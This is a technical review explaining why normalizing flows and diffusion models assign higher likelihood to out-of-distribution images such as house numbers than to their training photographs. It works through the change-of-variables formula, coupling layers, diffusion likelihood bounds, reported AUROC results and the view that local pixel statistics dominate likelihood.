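# Why normalizing flows and diffusion models assign high likelihood to out-of-distribution images

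## How flows and diffusion models give an image a likelihood

A generative model of images learns from a large collection of pictures and then produces similar new ones. Some generative models, including normalizing flows and diffusion models, can also take any picture and return its likelihood, a number for how likely the picture is under the distribution the model has learned. A normalizing flow turns an image into random noise through a chain of reversible steps, and it produces new images by running the chain backwards. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it produces new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it a little at a time.

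An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training set, and in-distribution if it is a new image from the same source. An obvious use for the likelihood is to detect OOD images, which should receive lower values than in-distribution ones. But many models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assign higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles, even though they never generate house numbers.

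### Density and the expectation it raised

The likelihood of an image is a probability density, which is probability per unit of volume. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) summarize this informally as "probability mass = density × volume" in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. A density can be far larger than one, but its integral over all possible images must equal one. For example, a quantity uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1 has a density of 10 across that range, because 10 × 0.1 = 1.

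Because the total probability is fixed, raising the density at the training images must lower it elsewhere. It seemed likely to fall for images of other kinds, which gave researchers hope of detecting unfamiliar images by their low likelihood. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) sets out this reasoning and shows where it is loose. A density that maximized the training objective would sit entirely on the training images and give nothing to any other image, including new images from the same source. Real flows assign similar likelihoods to training images and held-out test images, so much of their probability must lie away from the training images. Moving that probability from one kind of unseen image to another would not change the value of the training objective. Its location instead depends on the model's inductive bias,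 which is the tendency of an architecture and training procedure to produce some solutions rather than others among those that fit the training data.

There is a further looseness, which is easier to see with numbers in hand.

### The change of variables

A flow is an invertible function f that takes an image x and returns a list of numbers z = f(x), exactly as many as the image has pixel values. These numbers are the latents. The designer picks a simple distribution for them, nearly always a standard Gaussian, in which every latent is independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, an influential early flow for photographs, compute the density of an image with the change-of-variables formula:

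log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f(x)/∂x|

The formula has two terms, and much of the later dispute is over which one causes the problem. The latent-density term, log p_Z(f(x)), is the log-density of the latents under the Gaussian. It is highest when all the latents are zero and falls as they move away from zero. The volume term is the log of the absolute value of the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix that lists how much each latent changes when each pixel value changes. The absolute value of the determinant is the factor by which f stretches a small volume around x. Stretching raises the density of the image because f preserves the probability in a region while changing its volume. If f expands a small box around x to ten times its volume, both boxes hold the same probability, so the density in the small box is ten times that in the large one.

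For example, a flow could map a one-pixel image, whose brightness x is around 0.5, to the latent z = 10(x − 0.5). For x = 0.6, the latent is z = 1, and the standard Gaussian gives log p_Z(1) = −0.92 − 0.50 = −1.42, in natural logarithms. The flow stretches every interval tenfold, so the volume term is log 10 = 2.30. The sum is a log density of 0.88, or a density of about 2.4. At x = 0.5, the latent is 0 and the density is about 4.0.

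A straight line stretches all places equally, so in that example the volume term cannot favour one brightness over another. Suppose instead that z = x up to x = 1.9, that f then climbs twenty times as steeply until x = 1.91, and that it returns to its old slope after that. The point x = 0 maps to the most likely latent, z = 0, with no stretching, so its log-density is −0.92 and its density is 0.40. The point x = 1.905 maps to z = 2, towards the tail of the Gaussian, where the latent-density term is only −2.92. But its volume term is log 20 = 3.00, which brings its log-density to 0.08 and its density to 1.08, more than two and a half times the density at the centre. Yet the steep stretch is only 0.01 wide and holds about 1% of the probability, so only about one in a hundred samples from this flow lands there. The limit on total probability therefore does very little to limit the density in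 a region with very little volume.

### Coupling layers

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, 3,072 in all. Its Jacobian is therefore a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix, and computing the determinant of an arbitrary matrix of that size for every training image would be far too slow. Dinh and colleagues avoid the problem by building the flow out of affine coupling layers. Such a layer divides its input into two parts, x_a and x_b. It leaves x_a alone, and uses it to rescale and shift x_b:

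y_a = x_a

y_b = x_b · exp(s(x_a)) + t(x_a)

The multiplication goes value by value, and a neural network computes the log-scales s and the shifts t from x_a. Written in blocks, the Jacobian is

```
[     I                0          ]
[ ∂y_b/∂x_a    diag(exp(s(x_a)))  ]
```

Everything above the diagonal is zero, so the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, and its logarithm is the sum of the log-scales, Σ s_j(x_a). The lower-left block, which contains the complicated derivatives of the neural network, has no effect on the determinant. Inverting the layer with x_b = (y_b − t(x_a)) · exp(−s(x_a)) takes just as little computation, because it also needs only s and t as the network computes them going forward. The network can therefore be as deep and complex as the designer likes. Kirichenko and colleagues shift before scaling, (x_b + t) · exp(s), which changes the meaning of t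 but not the log-determinant.

Each layer changes only part of its input, so a flow stacks many layers and alternates which part stays fixed. Real NVP divides the pixels in a checkerboard pattern in some layers and divides the array by channel in others. The volume term of the whole flow is the sum of the layers' volume terms.

*Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018), the flow that most of the later experiments use, puts two simpler operations before each coupling layer. The first, actnorm, rescales and shifts each channel by learned constants. The second, an invertible 1 × 1 convolution, mixes the channels at each pixel with a learned matrix. The log-determinants of both operations depend only on the learned constants and the size of the array, so they are the same for all images of equal size. Any difference between the volume terms of two such images therefore comes from the coupling layers.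 If the scales in those layers are fixed at one, which Kingma and Dhariwal call additive coupling, the volume term is constant and the images' likelihoods can differ only through their latents.

### Splitting off latents at several scales

Real NVP and Glow work in stages, called scales, and stop transforming some of the values early, because passing all 3,072 values through every layer would take a lot of computation. In Glow, each scale starts with a squeeze, which stacks the four members of every 2 by 2 block of pixels as separate channels. This halves the array's height and width and makes it four times as deep, without changing any values. A run of flow steps then transforms the array. After that, the flow splits off half of the values as finished latents and passes the other half to the next scale, where the procedure repeats. At the last scale, all remaining values become latents.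 Real NVP does the same, except that it squeezes midway through a scale, between two sets of coupling layers, and skips the squeeze at the last scale.

The running example is the three-scale Glow that Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues applied to 32 by 32 colour images in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (2020). Each scale has 32 flow steps, and each step consists of the two simple operations and a coupling layer.

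| Scale | Array after the squeeze (height × width × channels) | Values entering | Latents split off | Values passed on | Flow steps behind each latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 × 16 × 12 | 3,072 | 1,536 | 1,536 | 32 |
| 2 | 8 × 8 × 24 | 1,536 | 768 | 768 | 64 |
| 3 | 4 × 4 × 48 | 768 | 768 | none | 96 |

Half of the latents therefore pass through only a third of the network, and three quarters are split off before the final scale. Dinh and colleagues split latents off early partly to save memory and computation and partly to spread the training signal through the network. They remarked that the latents split off first correspond to more local, fine-grained features.

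The log-likelihood divides along the same lines. Write h₀ for the image, h₁ and h₂ for the values passed on after scales 1 and 2, and z₁, z₂ and z₃ for the three groups of latents. Then

log p(x) = c₁ + c₂ + c₃, with cᵢ = log p_Z(zᵢ) + log |det ∂yᵢ/∂hᵢ₋₁|

where yᵢ is everything that scale i puts out: (h₁, z₁), then (h₂, z₂), then z₃ alone. Each scale has its own latent-density term and its own volume term. The last contribution, c₃, is also a complete log-density in its own right, namely that of the 768 numbers that reach the final scale. The relative size of the three contributions on real images is an empirical matter, and the leading explanation of the paradox depends on it.

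Many versions of Glow score z₁ under a Gaussian whose mean and variance a small network predicts from the later latents, and score z₂ the same way. Schirrmeister and colleagues instead score every group under a standard Gaussian. They point out that an ordinary coupling layer can already learn the same adjustment to the mean and variance, and they observed no appreciable difference in likelihood.

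### Likelihood from a diffusion model

A diffusion model turns an image into noise by mixing in more and more Gaussian noise. *Variational Diffusion Models* (Kingma, Salimans and colleagues, 2021) introduced a noise schedule learned jointly with the rest of the model, whereas earlier work fixed it in advance. The noisy version of an image x at time t is z_t = α_t x + σ_t ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and the image's weight α_t shrinks relative to the noise's weight σ_t as t runs from 0 to 1. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), α_t²/σ_t², is high for a nearly clean image and close to zero for almost pure noise. The neural network learns to estimate the clean image, or equivalently the noise, from z_t. Generation starts from pure noise and steps back towards t = 0, adding a little fresh randomness at each step.

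That randomness complicates the likelihood. Countless noisy paths could end at the same image, and its exact density would be an integral over all of them. What one can compute is a lower bound on log p(x), the evidence lower bound or ELBO. With its sign turned round it reads

−log p(x) ≤ prior loss + reconstruction loss + diffusion loss

The prior loss measures how far the noisiest version of the image is from pure noise. With a sensible setup, it is negligible. The reconstruction loss measures the error in recovering exact pixel values from the least noisy version. The diffusion loss covers all the noise levels in between.

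Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the work that made diffusion models competitive at generating pictures, used 1,000 noise levels and gave each its own term. The term compares two Gaussians: the one that describes a backward step when the clean image is known, and the one that the network supplies without knowing it. Kingma and colleagues reduce the comparison to something simpler. Moving from one noise level, t, to the next cleaner one, s, costs

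½ · (SNR(s) − SNR(t)) · ‖x − x̂(z_t)‖²

averaged over the random noise, where x̂ is the network's estimate of the clean image and the last factor is its squared error summed over all pixel values. Suppose the SNR rises from 100 to 110 over some stretch of the process and the squared error there stays at 0.4. That stretch then adds ½ × 10 × 0.4 = 2 to the negative log-likelihood, in natural-log units, or 2.9 bits. An image scores well if the network can denoise it well at every level.

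If the network is good enough, finer steps give a tighter bound. In the limit of infinitely many steps, the diffusion loss becomes half the integral of the squared error over the SNR, and the noise schedule affects it only through the highest and lowest SNR. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) walks through the derivation, which changes the integration variable from time to SNR. The likelihood therefore determines how much each noise level counts. Training for image quality allows other weightings, and Ho and colleagues got their best samples from a simplified objective that gives less weight to the lowest noise levels. The paradox may come from those levels, an explanation discussed later.

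There is also a way to turn the same trained network into a flow. For every noising process there is a deterministic process, without any randomness along the way, in which the distribution of images at each moment is identical. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, call its equation of motion the probability-flow equation:

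dx/dt = f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² ∇ₓ log p_t(x)

Here f(x, t) is the steady drift of the noising process (unrelated to the flow function f above), g(t) is the rate at which it adds noise, and the gradient ∇ₓ log p_t(x), known as the score, points in the direction in which the density of noisy images rises fastest. A denoising network supplies an estimate of the score. With that estimate in place, one follows the equation from the image x(0) to its endpoint x(T) in the noise, and the log-likelihood is

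log p(x(0)) = log p_T(x(T)) + ∫₀ᵀ ∇·f̃(x(t), t) dt

where f̃ is the whole right-hand side of the equation of motion. The divergence ∇·f̃ is the rate at which a small volume around the moving image expands. So the formula has the same two parts as before, with a latent-density term for the endpoint and a volume term that accumulates continuously instead of layer by layer. In practice a numerical solver traces the path and random probes estimate the divergence. The result is exact in the sense that more computation brings it as close to the true value as one likes.

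One network thus gives two likelihoods, and they need not agree. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (Song, Murray and colleagues, 2021) treats the noisy reverse process and the deterministic flow as separate probability models. We can compute the likelihood of the flow, but only a bound on that of the reverse process. The paper proves that the two models coincide if the network's output is exactly the score of some diffusion process that ends in the chosen noise distribution. A trained network only approximates this. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) also proves that learning the score by the standard method is not enough to maximize the likelihood of the deterministic flow. An experiment on the likelihoods of "a diffusion model" may therefore concern either quantity.

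### Bits per dimension, pixel noise and AUROC

Log-likelihoods of whole images are unwieldy, so researchers usually report bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of pixel values. Lower means more likely. The unit comes from data compression, where the negative log-likelihood in base 2 is the number of bits that an ideal code based on the model would need for the image. An uncompressed pixel value takes 8 bits. Kingma and Dhariwal report 3.35 bits per dimension for Glow on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. That comes to about 10,300 bits for an image that takes up 24,576 bits uncompressed. Even a gap of 0.1 bits per dimension between two such images amounts to 307 bits, which makes one about 10⁹² times as likely as the other.

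Real NVP had reached 3.49 on the same photographs. In 2020, Song and colleagues lowered this to 2.99 with a diffusion model and the probability-flow equation. They also applied the equation to the model of Ho and colleagues and got 3.28. The ELBO had given bounds of 3.70 and 3.75 for that model, depending on which of two versions of the training objective was used. Switching between the ELBO and the probability-flow likelihood can change the figure by more than switching between Glow and Real NVP.

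Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the link with compression holds only if a continuous density can be related to the probabilities of these discrete values. A flow trained directly on them could make its likelihood arbitrarily large by concentrating density in ever taller, thinner spikes at the whole numbers. The standard remedy is dequantization noise, a random amount between 0 and 1 added to each pixel value during training. This spreads the data across the gaps between whole numbers, so such spikes no longer raise the likelihood. The same image then gets slightly different latents on each pass. Schirrmeister and colleagues train with this noise, but when they use the likelihood to detect OOD images, they add a constant half step instead, which worked slightly better in their preliminary experiments. The diffusion model of Ho and colleagues doesn't need dequantization noise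 because its last step directly assigns a probability to each of the 256 possible values.

A likelihood-based detector flags every image whose likelihood is below a chosen threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes how well this works over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution image scores above a random OOD image. For example, if two in-distribution images have log-likelihoods of −3 and −5 and two OOD images have −4 and −6, the in-distribution image scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5. Below 0.5, OOD images tend to score higher than in-distribution ones, and the detector would do better if it flagged images above the threshold instead. Many papers report AUROC as a percentage.

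Five datasets recur in this literature. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, each 32 by 32 pixels. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains colour images of the same size, showing house-number digits cropped from street photographs. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, which researchers shrink to the size their model takes. MNIST contains small images of handwritten digits in white on black. FashionMNIST copies its format but contains greyscale pictures of clothing, shoes and bags.

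The two standard tests are to train a model on CIFAR-10 and test it on SVHN, and to train one on FashionMNIST and test it on MNIST. In both, the in-distribution scores should come from test images the model has not trained on. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that the AUROC can differ substantially between a dataset's training images and its test images, depending on the training setup. They could not compare their results with one earlier set of published figures because those were computed on the training images.

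## What has been observed

### The reports of 2018

In October 2018, two groups independently reported that image models gave images of house numbers (SVHN) higher likelihoods than the photographs they were trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a reduced version of Glow on CIFAR-10. Its average negative log-likelihood was 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 on SVHN. When trained on FashionMNIST, the model averaged 2.96 on FashionMNIST test images and 1.83 on MNIST.

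The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is about 3,300 bits per image, or 1.07 bits per dimension. Overfitting can explain little of it, because CIFAR-10's training and test images differ by only 0.08 bits per dimension. A few unusual images don't explain it either, because the whole distribution of SVHN scores is shifted towards higher likelihood. A Glow trained on SVHN itself averages 2.06 bits per dimension on SVHN test images. The CIFAR-10 model uses more bits than that on SVHN images, and more still on CIFAR-10 images.

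Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with a Glow trained on CelebA and tested on SVHN. A Glow trained on ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, assigned much higher likelihoods to SVHN than to ImageNet, and modestly higher ones to CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100. Real NVP behaved like Glow, as did two kinds of model that are not flows: a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged. Stopping the training early could not have helped either, because SVHN scored higher throughout.

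*WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) reports that the likelihood from a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.075. A random image of a house number from SVHN therefore received a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 test image more than nine times in ten. The reversal was much milder for a VAE trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, which had an AUROC of 0.423.

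In their less famous tests, the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 distinguished random noise from CIFAR-10 images perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, so it does not assign high likelihood to every unfamiliar input. But when they flipped the CIFAR-10 test images upside down, the AUROC was 0.506. A person would notice the flip at once, but the model's likelihood is practically useless for detecting it.

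### The same ranking in both directions

Kamkari and colleagues later tested both flows and diffusion models on 32 pairings of a training set with an OOD set, measuring how well uncorrected likelihood separates the two sets in each pairing. They used a spline flow instead of Glow because their Glow models produced images with visible artefacts. The coupling layers in a spline flow transform values along a flexible curve instead of just rescaling and shifting them. For the diffusion models, they used the likelihood from the probability-flow equation. The table gives the AUROCs for some of the pairs.

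| Trained on | OOD images | Flow | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.240 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.146 | 0.087 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.952 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.528 |

The diffusion figures come from a fairly coarse calculation, with 25 solver steps and 25 random probes per image. Kamkari and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST tests with finer settings. The ranking stayed the same, and the FashionMNIST result got slightly worse with more steps, so numerical error does not explain the ranking.

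The first six rows show a strong asymmetry, which Nalisnick and colleagues had already noticed in Glow. A model trained on CIFAR-10 fails to detect SVHN, yet a model trained on SVHN detects CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. SVHN gets the higher likelihood in both cases. Similarly, MNIST gets a higher likelihood than FashionMNIST whichever of the two the model was trained on. The SVHN model's AUROC of 0.987 therefore does not prove that it recognizes images like those it was trained on, since SVHN images would probably have received the higher likelihood anyway.

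For some pairs of datasets, a flow assigns higher likelihood to whichever one it was trained on. A flow trained on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, assigns higher likelihood to Omniglot than to MNIST, with an AUROC of 1.000. Training on MNIST reverses the order, with an AUROC of 0.796.

Omniglot also provides the clearest disagreement between flows and diffusion models. After training on FashionMNIST, the flow assigns higher likelihood to both Omniglot and MNIST than to clothing. The diffusion model also scores MNIST above clothing, but it scores Omniglot well below. This difference is hard to explain if any simple drawing receives a high likelihood. However, the comparison is imperfect because the flow used 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images and the diffusion model used versions enlarged to 32 by 32.

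Resizing images can greatly change detection results. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) cites earlier tests of a detection score other than likelihood on CIFAR-10 against CelebA. Its AUROC was 0.999 when the smaller images were enlarged, which blurs them, and 0.502 when the larger images were shrunk. Likelihood results for the same pair also vary. Choi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.756 with Glow, Kamkari and colleagues got 0.391 with their flow, and Bomatter and colleagues got 0.496 with a newer kind of flow. The reversal with SVHN is so large and consistent that an explanation has to account for it, but a slight difference between CelebA and CIFAR-10 in either direction is weak evidence.

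### The model's own samples

Kamkari and colleagues found that a model usually assigns lower likelihood to the images it generates than to either the test images or the OOD images. This is surprising because the model never generates the OOD images, such as house numbers for a model trained on CIFAR-10.

The next table shows this for flows. The third column is the ordinary AUROC, and the last column uses the flow's own samples in place of the test images.

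| Trained on | OOD images | Test image scores higher | Generated image scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.007 |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 0.796 | 0.000 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.014 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.921 | 0.948 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.970 |

The MNIST rows are the most surprising. The digits that the flow generates nearly always get lower likelihoods than clothing, although real digits get higher ones, which is why researchers had regarded MNIST models as sound. If the flow had learned the distribution of digits exactly, generated digits and test digits would come from the same distribution and score alike. The flow's distribution must therefore differ from that of real digits in a way that greatly affects the likelihood.

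The SVHN and CelebA flows are exceptions to this finding. Samples from the SVHN flow score well above CIFAR-10, and samples from the CelebA flow score well above everything except SVHN. Diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 show the general pattern at its most extreme, with an AUROC of 0.000 for their samples against SVHN. Diffusion models trained on SVHN are a weaker exception, with an AUROC of 0.774 for their samples against CIFAR-10.

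The evidence for diffusion models trained on MNIST is contradictory. One set of results in the paper gives 0.000 for generated digits against FashionMNIST, while another, computed on 512 images, gives 0.843. The smaller sample could not plausibly produce so large a difference, and the paper does not explain it. The claim that even MNIST models assign too little likelihood to their own samples is therefore well supported for the flow but uncertain for the diffusion model.

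### Blank images, sketches and noise

Single-colour images can receive much higher likelihoods than house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues gave their CIFAR-10 Glow a uniform grey image, with every pixel value at 128, and the model assigned it 0.589 bits per dimension, about a quarter of the figure for SVHN. The FashionMNIST Glow assigned 0.339 to a completely black image. At the other extreme, the CIFAR-10 model assigned random pixel values 15.8 bits per dimension, nearly twice the 8 bits that an uncompressed pixel value takes up.

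Real photographs show a similar pattern. Bomatter and colleagues found that the images scored highest by a model trained on CIFAR-10 were simple, with constant backgrounds. When they pooled the test images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, both the most and the least likely images came from CIFAR-10. So likelihood varies widely within CIFAR-10, and the two datasets' likelihoods overlap despite the gap between them.

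In a test of 19 kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 test images, reducing the contrast raised the likelihood above that of the originals, with an AUROC of 0.19, and so did Gaussian blur, at 0.20. All four kinds of random pixel noise lowered it, with AUROCs of about 1.00. Damage that removes detail tends to raise the likelihood, even though it makes the image less like the training data.

Adding slight noise to out-of-distribution images can remove their high likelihood. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, and added Gaussian noise to SVHN images before scoring them. Without noise, both models ranked SVHN too high. Once the standard deviation of the noise exceeded about 0.01, the AUROC was close to 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is a change of two or three brightness levels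 out of 256. The noisy images still clearly show house numbers, so their subject cannot be the reason for the high likelihood of the originals.

These tests mostly use tiny images, but the effect also occurs with more varied ones. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues, 2022) reports results for DenseFlow, a flow trained on ImageNet that gave some of the best likelihoods then available. Real ImageNet photographs had an average negative log-likelihood of 3.4, where lower means more likely. The average was 2.9 for ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of objects outside the ImageNet categories, and 2.5 for renditions, such as paintings and cartoons of familiar objects. Sketches, which are rare in ImageNet, had the lowest average, at 1.2.

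The same comparison included ordinary samples from a diffusion model, which scored 3.3, and samples from BigGAN, a different kind of generator, which scored 3.1. Both were slightly more likely than real photographs. The low likelihoods that Kamkari and colleagues found therefore apply to samples scored by the model that generated them, not to generated images in general.

Sehwag and colleagues wanted to use a diffusion model's likelihood estimate to find unusual photographs, which they assumed would score low. They compared the estimate for 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two standard measures of how typical an image is, both based on how many similar images lie nearby. It correlated poorly with both, even though the photographs came from the same source as the training data, so they abandoned it.

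### Newer models

The effect also appears in the newer kind of flow that Bomatter and colleagues tested, which has no coupling layers. Flow matching trains a neural network directly to predict a velocity for every point and time, and the model moves noise along these velocities to form images, much as in the probability-flow equation. When trained on CIFAR-10, it separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.105. The AUROC was 0.980 when it was trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, and 0.179 when it was trained on CelebA and tested against SVHN. All three values are close to those Kamkari and colleagues found with a spline flow.

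*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) again found that diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10. At higher resolution, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet did badly at detecting photographs of textures as out-of-distribution, but reasonably well with photographs of plants and animals.

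Testing how well a diffusion model removes noise from an image, instead of using the likelihood, runs into similar trouble. The two measures are closely related because the ELBO is built from denoising errors. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows that a model trained on CelebA produces plausible reconstructions of noisy house numbers. The errors for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap heavily, and for some pairs of datasets the unfamiliar images have the smaller errors.

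These observations all concern images. The reversal is rare in tabular data, according to the title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026).

### Facts to be explained

An explanation of the paradox has to account for at least these facts:

- SVHN outscores CIFAR-10, and MNIST outscores FashionMNIST, whichever dataset of the pair the model has trained on.
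- The effect appears in flows with and without coupling layers, in diffusion models, and in PixelCNNs and VAEs.
- Blank, blurred and low-contrast images score high, while a little added noise lowers the score sharply.
- Models do not generate the OOD images that they score so highly, and most of those tested give their own samples lower likelihoods still. SVHN models are an exception.
- A diffusion model trained on FashionMNIST scores MNIST too high but not Omniglot, whereas a flow scores both too high.

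## The view that detail captured at shallow scales dominates a flow's likelihood

By 2019 there were signs that likelihood depends less on what an image shows than on its surface properties. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) showed that background statistics can distort the likelihoods of autoregressive models such as PixelCNN. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that likelihood clearly falls as images become more complex. Schirrmeister and colleagues offered an explanation for both findings.

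This view consists of three claims. First, natural images of all kinds have similar low-level features, meaning those a network can extract in a few computational steps. Second, these features contribute most of the likelihood that a generative model gives to any image. Third, the network's architecture influences which features contribute most. In a convolutional network, which computes each value from a small window of neighbouring values, local features dominate.

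If this view is right, a flow trained on images of animals and vehicles mostly learns how nearby pixels relate. Nearby pixels in images of house numbers relate in the same way, so the flow gives those images a high likelihood too.

### Differences between neighbouring pixels

Schirrmeister and colleagues illustrated the shared statistics with a simple feature, the difference between a pixel's value and the mean of its neighbours. They plotted its histogram for CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny, a much larger and more varied collection of small images. All three histograms centre on zero, because most pixels resemble their neighbours, and their high-density regions overlap heavily. SVHN has the sharpest peak, so its images are the smoothest.

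House numbers score better than familiar photographs, and the overlap could explain only why they score about as well. The sharper peak can account for the rest, as a toy model shows. Suppose a model is only a distribution over these differences, with density exp(−|d|/b)/(2b) for a difference d. Maximum-likelihood training sets b to the average size of the differences in the training images. An image whose differences have average size m then gets a log-density of −log(2b) − m/b per pixel value. The table gives the result for rough images, with m = 10, and smooth images, with m = 5.

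| Toy model trained on | Rough images | Smooth images |
|---|---|---|
| Rough images (b = 10) | −4.00 | −3.50 |
| Smooth images (b = 5) | −4.30 | −3.30 |

The smooth images score higher under both models. A detector based on the first model would therefore fail and one based on the second would succeed, as happens with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, although neither model contains any information about objects. Smooth images also score somewhat higher under the model trained on them than under the other, as SVHN images did with Glow.

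This view also fits several of the stranger observations. In a blank image, every difference between a pixel and its surroundings is zero, so the image should have an extremely high likelihood, and it does. Blurring an image or lowering its contrast shrinks these differences and raises the likelihood. Noise enlarges them and has the most effect where they were close to zero, which may be why a change of two or three brightness levels is enough to remove SVHN's advantage. Turning a photograph upside down doesn't change the differences, which would explain why Glow's likelihood was no better than guessing at telling upright CIFAR-10 images from inverted ones.

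### How well local detail predicts the likelihood

The toy model contains only local detail, whereas Glow has 96 flow steps, and much of its likelihood could in principle come from shapes and objects. To find out how much local detail matters in practice, Schirrmeister and colleagues compared scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 if two scores give the same ordering of the images and is close to 0 if the orderings are unrelated.

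A crude score based only on the pixel differences had a correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihoods. The likelihoods from local Glow networks, whose input was limited to patches of 8 by 8 pixels, had a correlation above 0.95 with those from full Glow networks. Each patch covers a sixteenth of the area of a full image, so it can contain an edge or some fur but seldom a whole animal.

They also trained full Glows separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny. The correlation between the likelihoods of any two of these models was above 0.96. A Glow trained only on house numbers thus ranks images in almost the same order as one trained on animals and vehicles. The toy model would lead us to expect this, because its score falls as m rises whatever the training set, so any two versions of it rank images in the same order.

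These correlations are high, but they don't show how much of the likelihood comes from local detail and how much from global structure. Images with intricate objects usually have intricate textures too, so a score based on patches could track the full likelihood even if shape contributed a good deal to it. We would also expect high correlations between models trained on different data if every good density model gave high scores to simple images, which is a rival explanation.

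In *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) tested the hypothesis more directly by training a model that can use only local detail. They started from PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from all the pixels above it and to its left. Their local version uses only 24 of those pixels: seven in each of the three rows above, and three to the left in the same row. Each additional layer of an ordinary PixelCNN widens the area it draws on, so they restricted every layer after the first to one position at a time. Samples from the local model are consistent from one pixel to the next but show nothing recognizable.

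If local detail dominates the likelihood, this model should do nearly as well as the full one, especially on unfamiliar images. The table gives the results in bits per dimension. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
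| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 |

The local model shows the full paradox, giving SVHN a log-likelihood advantage of 1.12 bits per dimension over CIFAR-10, or about 3,400 bits per image. Using the rest of the image saves 0.13 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, or about 400 bits per image, and nothing on SVHN. Larger structures therefore favour the in-distribution images, but by far too little to reverse the order.

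Zhang and colleagues also varied the window size in the models trained on FashionMNIST. Widening the window from two pixels in each direction to five improved the score on FashionMNIST from 2.93 to 2.88 bits per dimension but worsened the score on MNIST from 1.48 to 1.51. The changes are small, but they suggest that structure beyond the immediate neighbourhood is specific to the training set. With a one-pixel window, the model did worse on every dataset, so the shared statistics extend a little further than adjacent pixels.

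This is strong evidence that local detail dominates, at least for PixelCNN. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because both versions are convolutional and comparing them cannot separate the network's influence from that of the images. Schirrmeister and colleagues' fully connected Glows provide more direct evidence on that question. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, object that the architecture of flows cannot be the full explanation if PixelCNN behaves in the same way. This objection is strong against explanations that rely on something peculiar to flows, such as splitting off latents early, but weaker against those that rely on a bias towards local features that flows and PixelCNN share.

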